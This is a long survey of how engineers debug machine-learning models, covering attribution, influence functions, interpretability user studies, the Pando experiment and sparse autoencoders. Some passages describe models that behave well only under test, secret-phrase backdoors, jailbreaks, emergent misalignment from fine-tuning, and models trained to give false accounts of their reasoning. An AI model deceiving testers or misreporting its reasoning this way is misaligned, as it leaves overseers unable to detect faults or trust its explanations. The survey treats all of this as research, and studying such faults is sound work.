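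Recall of facts was especially hard to trace, and it had no single origin that an engineer could delete. Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, and many that mentioned only one. Accuracy on facts that Wikipedia covered well fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each fact, an average of 19% named both halves and 66% named just one.

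Results are more encouraging for fine-tuning, where the datasets are smaller and the changes more distinct. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, starts to give malicious answers on other subjects. They mixed harmful and harmless examples in equal parts, scored each example, and retrained models with 7 and 8 billion weights on selected examples. Removing the highest-scoring examples made the models much less malicious. With insecure code, training on only the highest-scoring examples gave a malice score about ten times as high as training on all of them.

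Influence functions found different training data depending on what they were used to trace. One fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to training data about legal terms and tax relief. Kowal and colleagues got better results when, instead of the answer, they traced a direction in the model's activations that represents malice. Both calculations took nearly 20 minutes per 1,000 examples, or about two weeks for a million. A filter that only compares each example with the direction took 57 seconds per 1,000, but it sometimes failed completely when the harmful examples were about a very different subject, such as mistakes in mathematics.

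Different attribution methods can trace the same behaviour to different training examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick the method that supports a claim they already want to make. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores for language models corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting training examples.

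### Searching for a pattern or scoring examples

Because the behaviour involved a specific word, OpenAI's staff could count its occurrences by personality, by reward and by dataset. A search like this takes little effort, and anyone with access can check it by reading the matches. It fails when the data contains no recognisable sign of the behaviour. If a model turns malicious after learning from insecure code, its fine-tuning data may not contain a single malicious sentence, so a search for one would find nothing. In principle, influence scores are more useful in such cases because they don't depend on shared words.

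With either method, an investigator can mistake a symptom for the cause. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data probably contained so many goblins because earlier models had learned to write about them. Filtering them out weakens this feedback loop but does not correct the reward. Influence functions would have had the same limitation, since they rank training examples, which in reinforcement learning are the model's own outputs. Even if the top-ranked outputs had been full of goblins, someone would still have had to find out why they had earned high rewards.

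An engineer with no idea where to look could use influence scores to pick out a few hundred examples, read them for a common feature, and search the rest of the data and the rewards for that feature. The feature is only a suspected cause until someone retrains the model without it. Retraining is practical for a short round of fine-tuning but quickly becomes compute-intensive for pretraining. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* used small models, yet checking the scores by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on a single GPU.

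## When a debugger has to understand the model, and how far

Anthropic's engineers traced six faults by comparing dates, servers and prompts, and OpenAI's staff traced the goblins mainly by counting words. Neither team had to know how a network computes its answers. Hall and Burt nevertheless hold that debugging typically requires transparency, and Du, Liu and Hu (2018), in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, expect explanations to help developers see why a model might fail. The argument for this view has three premises and a conclusion:

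1. Any set of test results fits several mechanisms, meaning several accounts of how the model gets from an input to an output.
2. These mechanisms predict different failures on other inputs and call for different repairs.
3. Nobody can test every input.
4. Locating a fault therefore takes information that tells the mechanisms apart.

The conclusion leaves open where the information comes from. Showing that a debugger must look inside the model also requires showing that experiments on inputs cannot supply that information, and most of the disagreement is about this step.

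### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, the neural networks scored 0.86, while logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each feature of the patient, scored 0.77. The score is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.

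The project also tried a program that learned readable rules, and under one of these rules, patients with asthma had a lower predicted risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that their death rate was below average. Without that care, their risk would have been much higher, so a hospital that relied on the rule might have sent home the patients who most needed to be admitted.

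A model can be highly accurate on past patients whether it has learned how ill people are or how they fare after the usual treatment. But these two models would lead to different decisions about an asthmatic patient who has not yet been admitted, and they need different repairs. If the model is wrong only about asthma, deleting that feature may be enough. If it has absorbed the effects of treatment in general, any condition that alarms doctors could look protective.

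This uncertainty is why the project rejected the neural networks and chose logistic regression. Its researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, but they knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients. They were more worried about similar patterns they could not see, perhaps one that made pregnancy look safe. They also could not have tested every kind of patient. One of the project's datasets describes 14,199 patients by 46 features, and the 28 features with only two possible values are enough to allow 2²⁸, or about 268 million, combinations.

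Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used this dataset to train a model that people can read. It adds up 56 terms, 46 for single features and ten for pairs of features, and each term is a graph that an expert can inspect or redraw. If the total is s, the predicted probability of death is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A total of −2.2 means a risk of about 10%, close to the average. If the asthma term then subtracted 0.5, the risk would fall to 6.3%, and setting that term to zero would bring it back to 10%.

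The graphs showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause and recommended further investigation. Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy. It scored 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, the best-known opaque method they tried, and 0.843 for logistic regression. But a table of 46 medical features is much easier to split into separate terms than a conversation is.

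The graphs helped people notice a dangerous pattern, but explaining it took knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the graphs as causal, because adding or removing a related feature and retraining would change the graphs for the other features. Whether the pattern is a fault depends on the system's purpose. Caruana (2022) considers the original model correct for an insurer, who wants to know how patients fare under normal care, but thinks it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments.

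### What experiments on inputs can settle

The pneumonia project could have learned a good deal about its neural networks without examining their internals. An engineer could change asthma from "yes" to "no" in a patient's record and compare the predictions before and after. Doing this for every feature of every patient would take about 650,000 runs, which is little work for a modern computer. The results would show whether the network treated asthma, chest pain or lung disease as protective. Karvonen and colleagues used edits of this kind to trace Gemma's coding error to two variable names.

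Text is harder to edit systematically because it has no fixed list of features. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. An engineer can test only a few and has to guess which ones will distinguish between the suspected mechanisms.

That matters less when future inputs resemble the tested ones. By the rule of three, 3,000 runs without a failure on randomly chosen requests put the failure rate on such requests below about 0.1%, whatever the mechanism. The pneumonia model would have broken this condition once hospitals used its predictions to decide whom to admit, because patients would no longer have received the care on which the predictions depended.

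The same repair can sometimes fix failures with different mechanisms. When the previous version works, engineers can roll back a change before they know why it caused trouble, as Anthropic did with its sampling code. They need to know more when there is no good version to return to, or when they want to keep the change and remove only its side effect.

### The comparison with medicine

Some critics cite medicine to argue that reliable results matter more than explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century and are still uncertain how it works. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed otherwise. On this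 view, developers should test a model thoroughly for each intended use, and a hospital that chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to understand puts patients at risk.

The same critics read the pneumonia case differently, as a problem with the data. The data did not fully record the treatment each patient received, so they could not show who would survive without it. Someone who had asked what the data could support might have foreseen the problem without seeing any of the model's rules. This is a fair point about the cause, but the right question is easier to ask after a strange rule has drawn attention to the data.

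Debugging also differs from prescribing because a debugger usually has to change the system that failed, whereas a doctor can try another drug if the first doesn't work. Peng (2017) writes in *When do we need interpretability?* that a lack of interpretability is fine "until it's not", and that people who want to fix a machine need to know where its levers are. Those levers may be in the prompt or the serving code, where a debugger can move them without understanding the network.

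A clinical trial also tests a drug that will stay the same afterwards, whereas a machine-learning system can change. Anthropic made three harmful changes to Claude Code within seven weeks, so a trial of one version would have revealed little about the next. Some trials would also be dangerous. If a trial had let the pneumonia model decide whom to admit, it could have exposed the model's fault only by sending asthmatic patients home. Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to change people's care just to collect better data.

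*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI that lacks explanations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve people's working understanding of a system.

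The medical comparison is most convincing for checking a repair, because failure rates before and after a change are just as informative when nobody knows why the repair works. These rates do not help engineers decide which repair to try.

### Behaviour that misleads the tester

Some faults might escape any reasonable set of experiments on inputs. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, bases its case for reading a model's internals largely on such faults. Developers set the conditions under which a model learns, but nobody designs the resulting mechanisms, so developers cannot reliably predict harmful behaviour or rule it out. Deception is especially hard to test for, because a deceptive model may behave well whenever someone is checking. Amodei compares such tests to asking people whether they are terrorists. Jailbreaks, prompts that get around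 a model's safeguards, are a related problem because developers can find them only by trial and error.

If a model recognises tests, or has a backdoor that responds to one secret phrase, a good mechanism and a bad one may produce the same outputs on every input a tester tries. Information from inside the model could then distinguish them. But this argument covers only faults that testing may not reveal. Gemma's coding error and OpenAI's goblins appeared in the outputs, where anyone could count them.

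It is unclear whether current tools can provide this information. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and other teams looked for it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The exercise shows that the tools can help, but not that the teams needed them. Amodei also reports that researchers had found more than 30 million internal features in Claude 3 Sonnet, while even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei expected the full equivalent of a medical scan for a model to take five to ten years.

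### Pando

An experiment that measures how much access to a model's internals helps an investigator has to control how much the investigator can learn by asking the model. If the model readily describes its fault, researchers may credit a tool with a finding they could have made by asking. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, therefore trained some models to explain themselves truthfully, some misleadingly and some not at all.

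Researchers fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, to give yes/no answers according to planted rules. Each copy received ten pieces of information, called fields, and decided whether to buy a car, watch a film or report a policy violation. Its rule was a randomly generated decision tree that used one to four of those fields. A two-field rule might accept new cars below $60,000 and used cars below $40,000, whatever their colour or horsepower.

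A third of the copies learned to give the true reason after each answer. Another third learned to give a false reason that named only irrelevant fields, such as colour. The rest were not trained to explain their answers. Each combination of task, number of fields and type of explanation had 20 copies.

The investigator was an AI model, GPT-5.1, which saw a copy's answers to ten random inputs and wrote down the rule it inferred. A second AI model then applied this rule to 90 other inputs, and the score was the share of answers that matched the copy's own. In some conditions, the investigator also received one extra source of information:

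- **The copy's own explanation.** The researchers started its reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let it continue.
- **Gradients.** The researchers calculated these for the choice between yes and no, field by field. Relevance patching is a modified version of this calculation.
- **Sparse autoencoder features.** A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits activations into many features, of which only a few are active at once.
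- **Circuit tracing.** This follows the influence of internal features on one another and on the answer.

| Information besides the ten answers | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The copy's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
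| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| None, using a program that assumes a decision tree | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Most of these averages have a margin of error of about 2 points. Both gradient methods beat the investigator that saw only the ten answers, whatever kind of explanation the copies had learned to give. When the explanations were true, asking the copy worked better than any white-box method. When they were missing or false, gradients worked better, with gains of roughly 3 to 5 points over the ten answers alone. The investigator did slightly worse with false explanations than with none.

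The program in the last row used no information from inside the copies. It generated decision trees that fitted the ten answers and combined their votes. With false explanations, it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching. Knowing the form of the rule therefore helped nearly as much as reading the model's gradients, but people debugging real models seldom know it.

With only three answers, relevance patching raised accuracy by about 10 points when explanations were missing or false, but this advantage shrank as the number of answers grew. Testing inputs and inspecting internals can partly replace each other, so white-box access is most valuable when few tests are available.

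Accuracy may understate how much gradients help locate a fault, because predicting an answer requires the exact thresholds as well as the right fields. Zhong and colleagues also scored how well the investigator identified the fields, penalizing it for fields it missed and fields it wrongly named. Without explanation training, relevance patching raised this score from 61.6% to 78.4%. For rules with four fields, it raised the score by 22.7 points but accuracy by less than 4 points. An engineer who knows which fields matter can find the thresholds with further tests.

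The other white-box tools failed largely because their readings described the input instead of the decision. In the car-buying models, 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores was explained by whether a field belonged to the rule. For the logit lens, which turns activations at each layer into guesses about the next token, only 2% was explained by whether the field belonged to the rule, and 47% by which field it was. An AI agent later spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the investigator, and gained only 1 to 2 points over relevance patching.

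These results come from a small model with simple rules and clearly labelled fields. Zhong and colleagues consider this a favourable setting, so they worry that most tools failed in it. But the inputs were also random, whereas a debugger can choose each test based on the previous result. Changing one field at a time would probably have made the black-box investigator stronger. The copies without explanation training may become more relevant to practice, since frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

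### A limit on what internals can add

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a white-box tool can improve predictions:

0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

- D is the set of answers already seen, and V is the model's own explanation.
- W is the output of the white-box tool.
- X is a new input, and Y is the model's yes/no answer to it.
- Acc\* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets.
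- I is the amount of information that W adds about Y for someone who already has D, V and X.

The best predictor always chooses the more probable answer, so its accuracy is 50% plus the average distance between its probability of "yes" and 50%. A tool can increase this distance only by shifting the probability, and the average shift is at most the square root of half the information the tool adds (Pinsker's inequality).

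The formula measures information in nats. Settling a yes/no question with even odds takes 0.69 nats. If a tool adds 0.01 nats, about a seventieth of that, accuracy rises by at most √(0.01/2) ≈ 0.071, or about 7 percentage points. Quadrupling the information only doubles this limit. If the tool adds no information beyond the answers and the explanation, the limit is zero, even if the tool describes the network in detail.

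A tool can come close to the limit when the predictor would otherwise have to guess between two equally likely answers. A clue that is right 57% of the time then adds just under 0.01 nats and raises accuracy by 7 points. But when the predictor is already 90% sure of an answer, a clue that moves its confidence to 85% or 95% never changes its choice, so it doesn't improve accuracy.

The limit applies to a perfect predictor, and real investigators can gain more than it allows. GPT-5.1 did worse than the decision-tree program given the same ten answers, so it was not using all the information it had. Some of the benefit of relevance patching may have come from directing GPT-5.1 to the right fields. A tool can be worth using even when the test results already contain everything it reveals.

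### Choosing among the four degrees

A debugger should use the degree of interpretability that takes the least work and can still distinguish between the remaining explanations for a failure. The debugger should stop when all of those explanations call for the same repair.

| Degree | When it is likely to be enough | When to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Records of versions, prompts, settings and servers | The failure began with a release or affects only some servers | It appears wherever the model runs |
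| Experiments on inputs | Someone can name the suspected causes, edit them and safely run the tests | Nobody can guess the trigger, or tests are scarce or dangerous |
| Attribution | There are too many parts to edit one by one, and the scores can narrow the list | The scores do not separate the remaining explanations |
| Activations and weights | The model may behave differently under test, or the repair has to target something inside it | No further degree remains, so other evidence has to decide |

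How far a debugger has to understand the model also depends on who has to make the repair. The experiment with the variable names is enough for a programmer who runs into Gemma's range error, but Google's developers would need to understand more because they would have to correct the training.

A debugger can easily get the model's own explanation at any stage, but should test it before relying on it, as the copies with false explanations show. Attribution scores and readings of activations also only suggest a cause, which the debugger has to confirm with an edit or an ablation. A reading from inside the model is most needed when the trigger is unknown and the failure has never appeared, but it is also hardest to check then, because there is no failure rate to measure.

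## Whether explanations help people see that a model is faulty

In the *Pando* experiment, an AI model read the explanations and worked out the planted rules. In most teams a person does this, and an accurate explanation doesn't help if that person misses or misinterprets what it shows. Many of the best-known experiments on whether explanations help people spot faults date from 2018 to 2022, before chatbots were common. They used image classifiers and models that make predictions from tables of data. The aids they tested were attribution scores for the parts of an input and models simple enough for a person to see how they work.

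### A worked attribution

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) used a model that a person can check by hand. It estimates the price of a New York apartment by starting from a fixed amount and adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

An engineer can attribute a prediction to the features by comparing the apartment with an ordinary one and multiplying the difference in each feature by that feature's weight. Both apartments in this example have one bedroom.

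| Feature | Ordinary apartment | Unusual apartment | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | 1 | 3 | $350,000 | +$700,000 |
| Square feet | 788 | 726 | $1,000 | −$62,000 |

The model therefore values the unusual apartment $638,000 higher, although it is smaller and few people with one bedroom need three bathrooms. The attribution points to the fault, which is that the model ignores the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. However, the scores depend on which apartment is used for comparison. If that apartment had two bathrooms, the unusual apartment's bathrooms would contribute only $350,000.

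A neural network has no single weight for each feature, but its gradient plays a similar role, though it changes from one input to another. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a comparison input to the actual one, then multiplies it by the difference between the two inputs. SmoothGrad averages the gradients for several copies of the input with random noise added. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input, and SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the features using a rule from game theory. For images, software usually displays the scores as a heat map, or saliency map, that highlights the highest-scoring pixels.

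### Faults that attributions reveal

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted several faults in image classifiers to see which ones attributions would reveal. They sort faults, which they call bugs, into three classes:

- **Data contamination** is a defect in the training examples or their labels.
- **Model contamination** is a defect in the weights, for instance when a coding error resets some of them to random values.
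- **Test-time contamination** is a defect in the inputs the finished model receives, such as pictures unlike any in its training data.

Attributions did best on a fault in the training data. The researchers pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. It could sort pictures of empty sky and empty forest with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. They compared the heat map from each of 15 attribution methods with a map of the credit that method gave to the background alone. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity ranged from 0.78 to 0.98. In a stricter comparison, with a map that spread all the credit evenly over the background, thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and the other two scored below 0.08, so how well a method does depends partly on the measure.

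Wrong labels were much harder to see. Adebayo and colleagues swapped the labels of 10% of the training pictures and compared these pictures' heat maps with those from a network trained on the correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so an engineer could not reliably pick out the mislabelled pictures by eye. Influence functions looked more promising in early trials.

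To study model contamination, the researchers reset the weights of a trained network one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. Several methods, including Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet, produced almost the same heat maps as before the reset. These methods change the rules for passing scores back through the network, which makes their heat maps nearly independent of the higher layers. An engineer using one of them would see a normal-looking heat map even if the network's last layers were random.

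Heat maps could also mislead viewers when the inputs were unfamiliar to the network. The researchers gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits and to one trained on clothing. With plain gradients, the two networks' heat maps had a similarity of 0.70, but the correlation between their pixel rankings was only about 0.001. A program comparing the rankings would have detected a difference that a person might miss.

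An attribution can also highlight something that is not a fault. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs to the training recordings of an emotion-recognition model, so that the model learned to rely on the coughs. The attribution method located them with a score of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it also gave a cough some importance in a model trained on the original recordings, perhaps because the unfamiliar sound affected that model slightly. *Feature salience* (2026) reports tests with watermarks and changes in lightness, and argues that attributions depend on how much a feature stands out, not on how informative it is for the task.

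Finding such accidental clues is still a significant challenge for current interpretability methods, according to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026).

### Judging a model by its answers

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, a model's breed predictions and the heat maps. They then rated whether the company should sell the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings for three of the five models.

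| Model | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Learned the backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The testers also rejected a model whose top layer had random weights and one tested on breeds it had not been trained on. For these two models and the one with wrong labels, they relied mainly on the predictions, since they could see that a breed was wrong without a heat map.

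Heat maps should matter most for the model that learned the backgrounds, because it can give right answers for the wrong reason. Most testers said its heat maps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, yet many did not conclude that the model was unfit to sell. They rejected it less firmly than the other faulty models, and with integrated gradients they gave it the same median rating as the model without a fault.

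Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people rely primarily on predictions. The heat maps may still have had some effect, since the median fell from 4 to 2 with the other two methods. The researchers also note that people may have relied on the predictions because they could judge them. People might use heat maps differently in a field they know little about.

### Transparent models and unusual cases

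If a model is simple enough, a person can look at its weights instead of relying on attributions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether this helps in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but the researchers chose apartments for which both versions nearly always made the same prediction.

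People who saw a two-feature model with its weights shown were best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model with its weights hidden. Most participants would have done better by accepting the model's prediction.

The model greatly overpriced the one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first experiment, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, which cut prices to a tenth to match typical American homes, had the same result. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared.

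The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a red warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. These participants made better estimates, and seeing the weights no longer made a difference. Without the warning, participants who saw the weights again did worse than those who didn't.

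The participants were members of the public correcting single predictions, which is a different task from debugging a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues themselves used the weights to choose the unusual apartments, after seeing that the model would add $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the apartment's other features. The weights helped them find the model's weak points, but made a failure harder to notice for people busy with another task. The researchers suggest hiding a model's internals until a user asks for them.

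### Data scientists and planted data problems

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether someone had earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Six had a model with readable graphs, like the later pneumonia model, and five had SHAP charts of a less transparent one. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise.

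| Problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| For 10% of high earners, the real age had been replaced with 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| The data were from 1994 and might not suit present conditions | 10 of 11 |
| The same type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Two features recorded the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
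| Twenty misclassified people were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

Participants found about 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though a question directed them to each one and any sign of confusion or suspicion earned credit. They rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw that being 38 seemed to raise income more than any other age and did not know why, but said "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". All 11 had a tool, so the study can't show whether they would have found more or fewer problems without one.

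Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists using the same data and models. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less confident in the explanations. Few people in either group said they suspected a problem with the data, the model or the tool. Across the whole survey, about two thirds rated the model as ready to deploy. Among those shown the altered charts, more experienced data scientists were less inclined to deploy it.

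People read the transparent model's graphs more accurately than the SHAP charts and found the graphs less tiring to use.

### How practitioners search for faults in vision models

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, gave 18 machine-learning practitioners an hour each to examine a faulty model that recognised ten species of birds. In its training pictures, every Gila woodpecker appeared with a cactus and no other bird did, so the model learned to recognise the species by the cactus. It also recognised pine grosbeaks by the red colour of the males, and confused the yellow females with goldfinches. Participants could look through the model's errors, heat maps, written summaries of the features it used, and notes on what a bird expert would look for.

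Two thirds of the participants found faults. Participants earned one point for a fault with a suitable repair and half a point for a fault without one, and the average score was 3.5. These results are better than those of Kaur and colleagues, but the two studies are hard to compare. After letting participants explore freely, the researchers discussed four particular failures with them. They also left three experienced participants out of their charts. These three had found fewer than two faults each, and their usual way of debugging did not fit the tool.

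Participants mostly investigated wrong answers. They didn't think to look for faults behind right answers unless the researchers prompted them, although some found such a fault while studying an error. They therefore paid little attention when the model correctly labelled a woodpecker by relying on the cactus in the image.

Once participants had noticed a failure, the explanations helped them suggest specific causes and repairs. After seeing that the model relied on red to identify pine grosbeaks, for instance, some proposed separate categories for males and females. But others settled on a cause after looking at only a few heat maps. One decided that colour was misleading the model about most species and did not check further. Some assumed that any feature highlighted in a correctly classified picture must be a good clue, and so blamed the features highlighted in misclassified ones. They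 reconsidered when the researchers warned them about this.

In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners about how they would check a model that recognises rooms for blind users. The practitioners mentioned almost no explanations except heat maps, which they used to look for suspicious features, judge whether a network had memorised its training data, make a last check before release and reassure clients. One practitioner stopped looking at heat maps when accuracy reached 99.9%. But a model can be that accurate while relying on the wrong feature, such as the cactuses in pictures of woodpeckers, if the test pictures contain that feature too.

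Only three of the 18 directly tested their theories about a cause, for example by covering part of a picture and running the model again. Others often changed the training and looked for an improvement. This usually takes longer, and an improvement may have some other cause, such as the extra training data.

Explanations are often used to reassure people. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* and found that interpretability work often aimed to build trust between colleagues as well as trust in models. The heat maps that best reassure a client are probably not the ones that reveal a problem, so a team looking for faults may need to choose its examples differently.

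### Why these aids are hard to test

To measure whether an explanation helps people find a fault, researchers have to know what the fault is, so they usually plant one. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, argue that the choice of fault can determine the result. In one earlier dataset, the word "text" appeared at a random place in each positive film review and "video" in each negative one. The sentences no longer made sense, so people could discover the fault without any explanation.

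Idahl and colleagues made a more natural fault by deleting from a dataset every negative review that contained the word "movie". A model trained on the remaining reviews learned to treat "movie" as praise. Its accuracy on test reviews containing the word fell to 47.5%, no better than guessing, which confirmed that it had learned the planted rule. Researchers have to check this each time, because a model may ignore a planted clue if it can find an easier one.

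Researchers also have to choose which cases people see. "Movie" appeared in fewer than 3.3% of the reviews. Someone who studies the explanations for 20 random reviews has at most a 49% chance of seeing the word, and would need at least 90 reviews for a 95% chance. Many experiments avoid this problem by showing only affected cases. Adebayo and colleagues, for example, put every bird and dog in their background test on a planted background. Such tests measure whether people recognise a fault when shown affected cases, but not how long they would take to find it among thousands of ordinary ones.

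A comparison group is also important, since people may pay closer attention simply because they have something extra to look at. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which 1,150 online participants learned to predict an image classifier's decisions. To control for attention, the researchers gave some participants uninformative explanations, which made their predictions worse than those of people who had no explanations.

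Researchers can evaluate an explanation tool by scoring the work people do with it instead of relying on their opinions of it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) treats debugging as a decision in which a developer studies a model's predictions and explanations, then changes the model. The score is the changed model's accuracy on new data. If other developers do the same task with only the predictions, the difference in scores is the gain from using the tool, called its uplift.

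### Explanations written by language models

People can read a language model's written explanation without learning to interpret a chart, but they still seem to judge it largely by whether they agree with the answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on chains of reasoning that contained known types of errors. Trust was most strongly associated with agreeing with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed, and people who agreed and trusted more tended to detect fewer errors. Missing steps were especially easy to overlook, perhaps because readers filled them in themselves. These are correlations, so people may have missed errors because they trusted the model, or trusted it because they had seen no errors.

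In a fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who received written explanations said they used them in their decisions, and rated what they were given as more helpful than participants without explanations did. One reported that the explanations sometimes revealed "errors in the AI's logic", but some who read about the AI's uncertainty found the text contradictory and confusing. The ratings are weak evidence that people caught more errors, since the data scientists studied by Kaur and colleagues were also confident while missing most of the planted problems.

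Eight of the nine experienced users surveyed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) said they sometimes or often read a model's reasoning, but popular chat products often hide the intermediate steps, which makes errors harder to trace. Even when the steps are visible, reading them takes work. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) cites earlier findings that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer, and that people do so only when it takes little effort. The study tests separately whether people can detect flawed reasoning and whether they can find the step where it went wrong.

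Finding that step locates the error in one answer, but not the fault that caused it. The written steps may also be false, as in some of the *Pando* models, and a reader who checks only their logic could miss this.

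## Reading a language model's internal activations

A model produces activations whether or not it explains itself, so they are evidence that does not depend on what it writes about its reasons. Activations are long lists of unlabelled numbers, but researchers have built several tools that turn them into something a person or an AI agent can read. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to test whether these tools help an investigator find a fault.

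### Sparse autoencoders

At each layer of a language model, every token has an activation made up of thousands of numbers. A single number rarely corresponds to a single concept, because the model represents concepts as overlapping combinations of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions:

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

- a is the activation, and b is a fixed list of numbers that the autoencoder learns.
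- d₁, d₂ and so on are directions, each a list as long as a.
- f₁, f₂ and so on are the strengths of the latents, one for each direction. For any one activation, nearly all of them are zero.

Training pushes the autoencoder to rebuild activations accurately while keeping few latents active. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 4), b is zero, and the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the activation as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. Training favours using the third direction alone because that needs one active latent instead of two.

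Researchers have to work out what a latent represents, because nobody decides it in advance. They read the texts that activate the latent most strongly, often with an AI model's help, and apply the logit lens to its direction to see which words it makes more probable.

These labels can be unreliable. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list known problems with sparse autoencoders, including latents that never activate, duplicate latents, concepts that split across several latents, and latents that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. The last problem is especially serious for debugging. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* argues that a method must find the same mechanism on every run, because otherwise an apparent fault in the model's reasoning may be noise.

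An autoencoder can also lose information. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) tried to predict when GPT-2 Small, a very small model from 2019, would fail a simple language task. The autoencoder's best single latent separated failures from successes with a score of 0.839, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the raw activations scored 0.929. Most of the latent's signal came from the wording of the test sentences, which often contained the same ambiguous word, so the score might be very different on other text.

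### Steering

A latent can be active during a failure without helping to cause it. Steering tests this by adding a multiple s of the latent's direction d to the model's activations a while the model generates text, so that a becomes a + s·d. A positive s strengthens whatever the direction represents, and a negative s weakens it.

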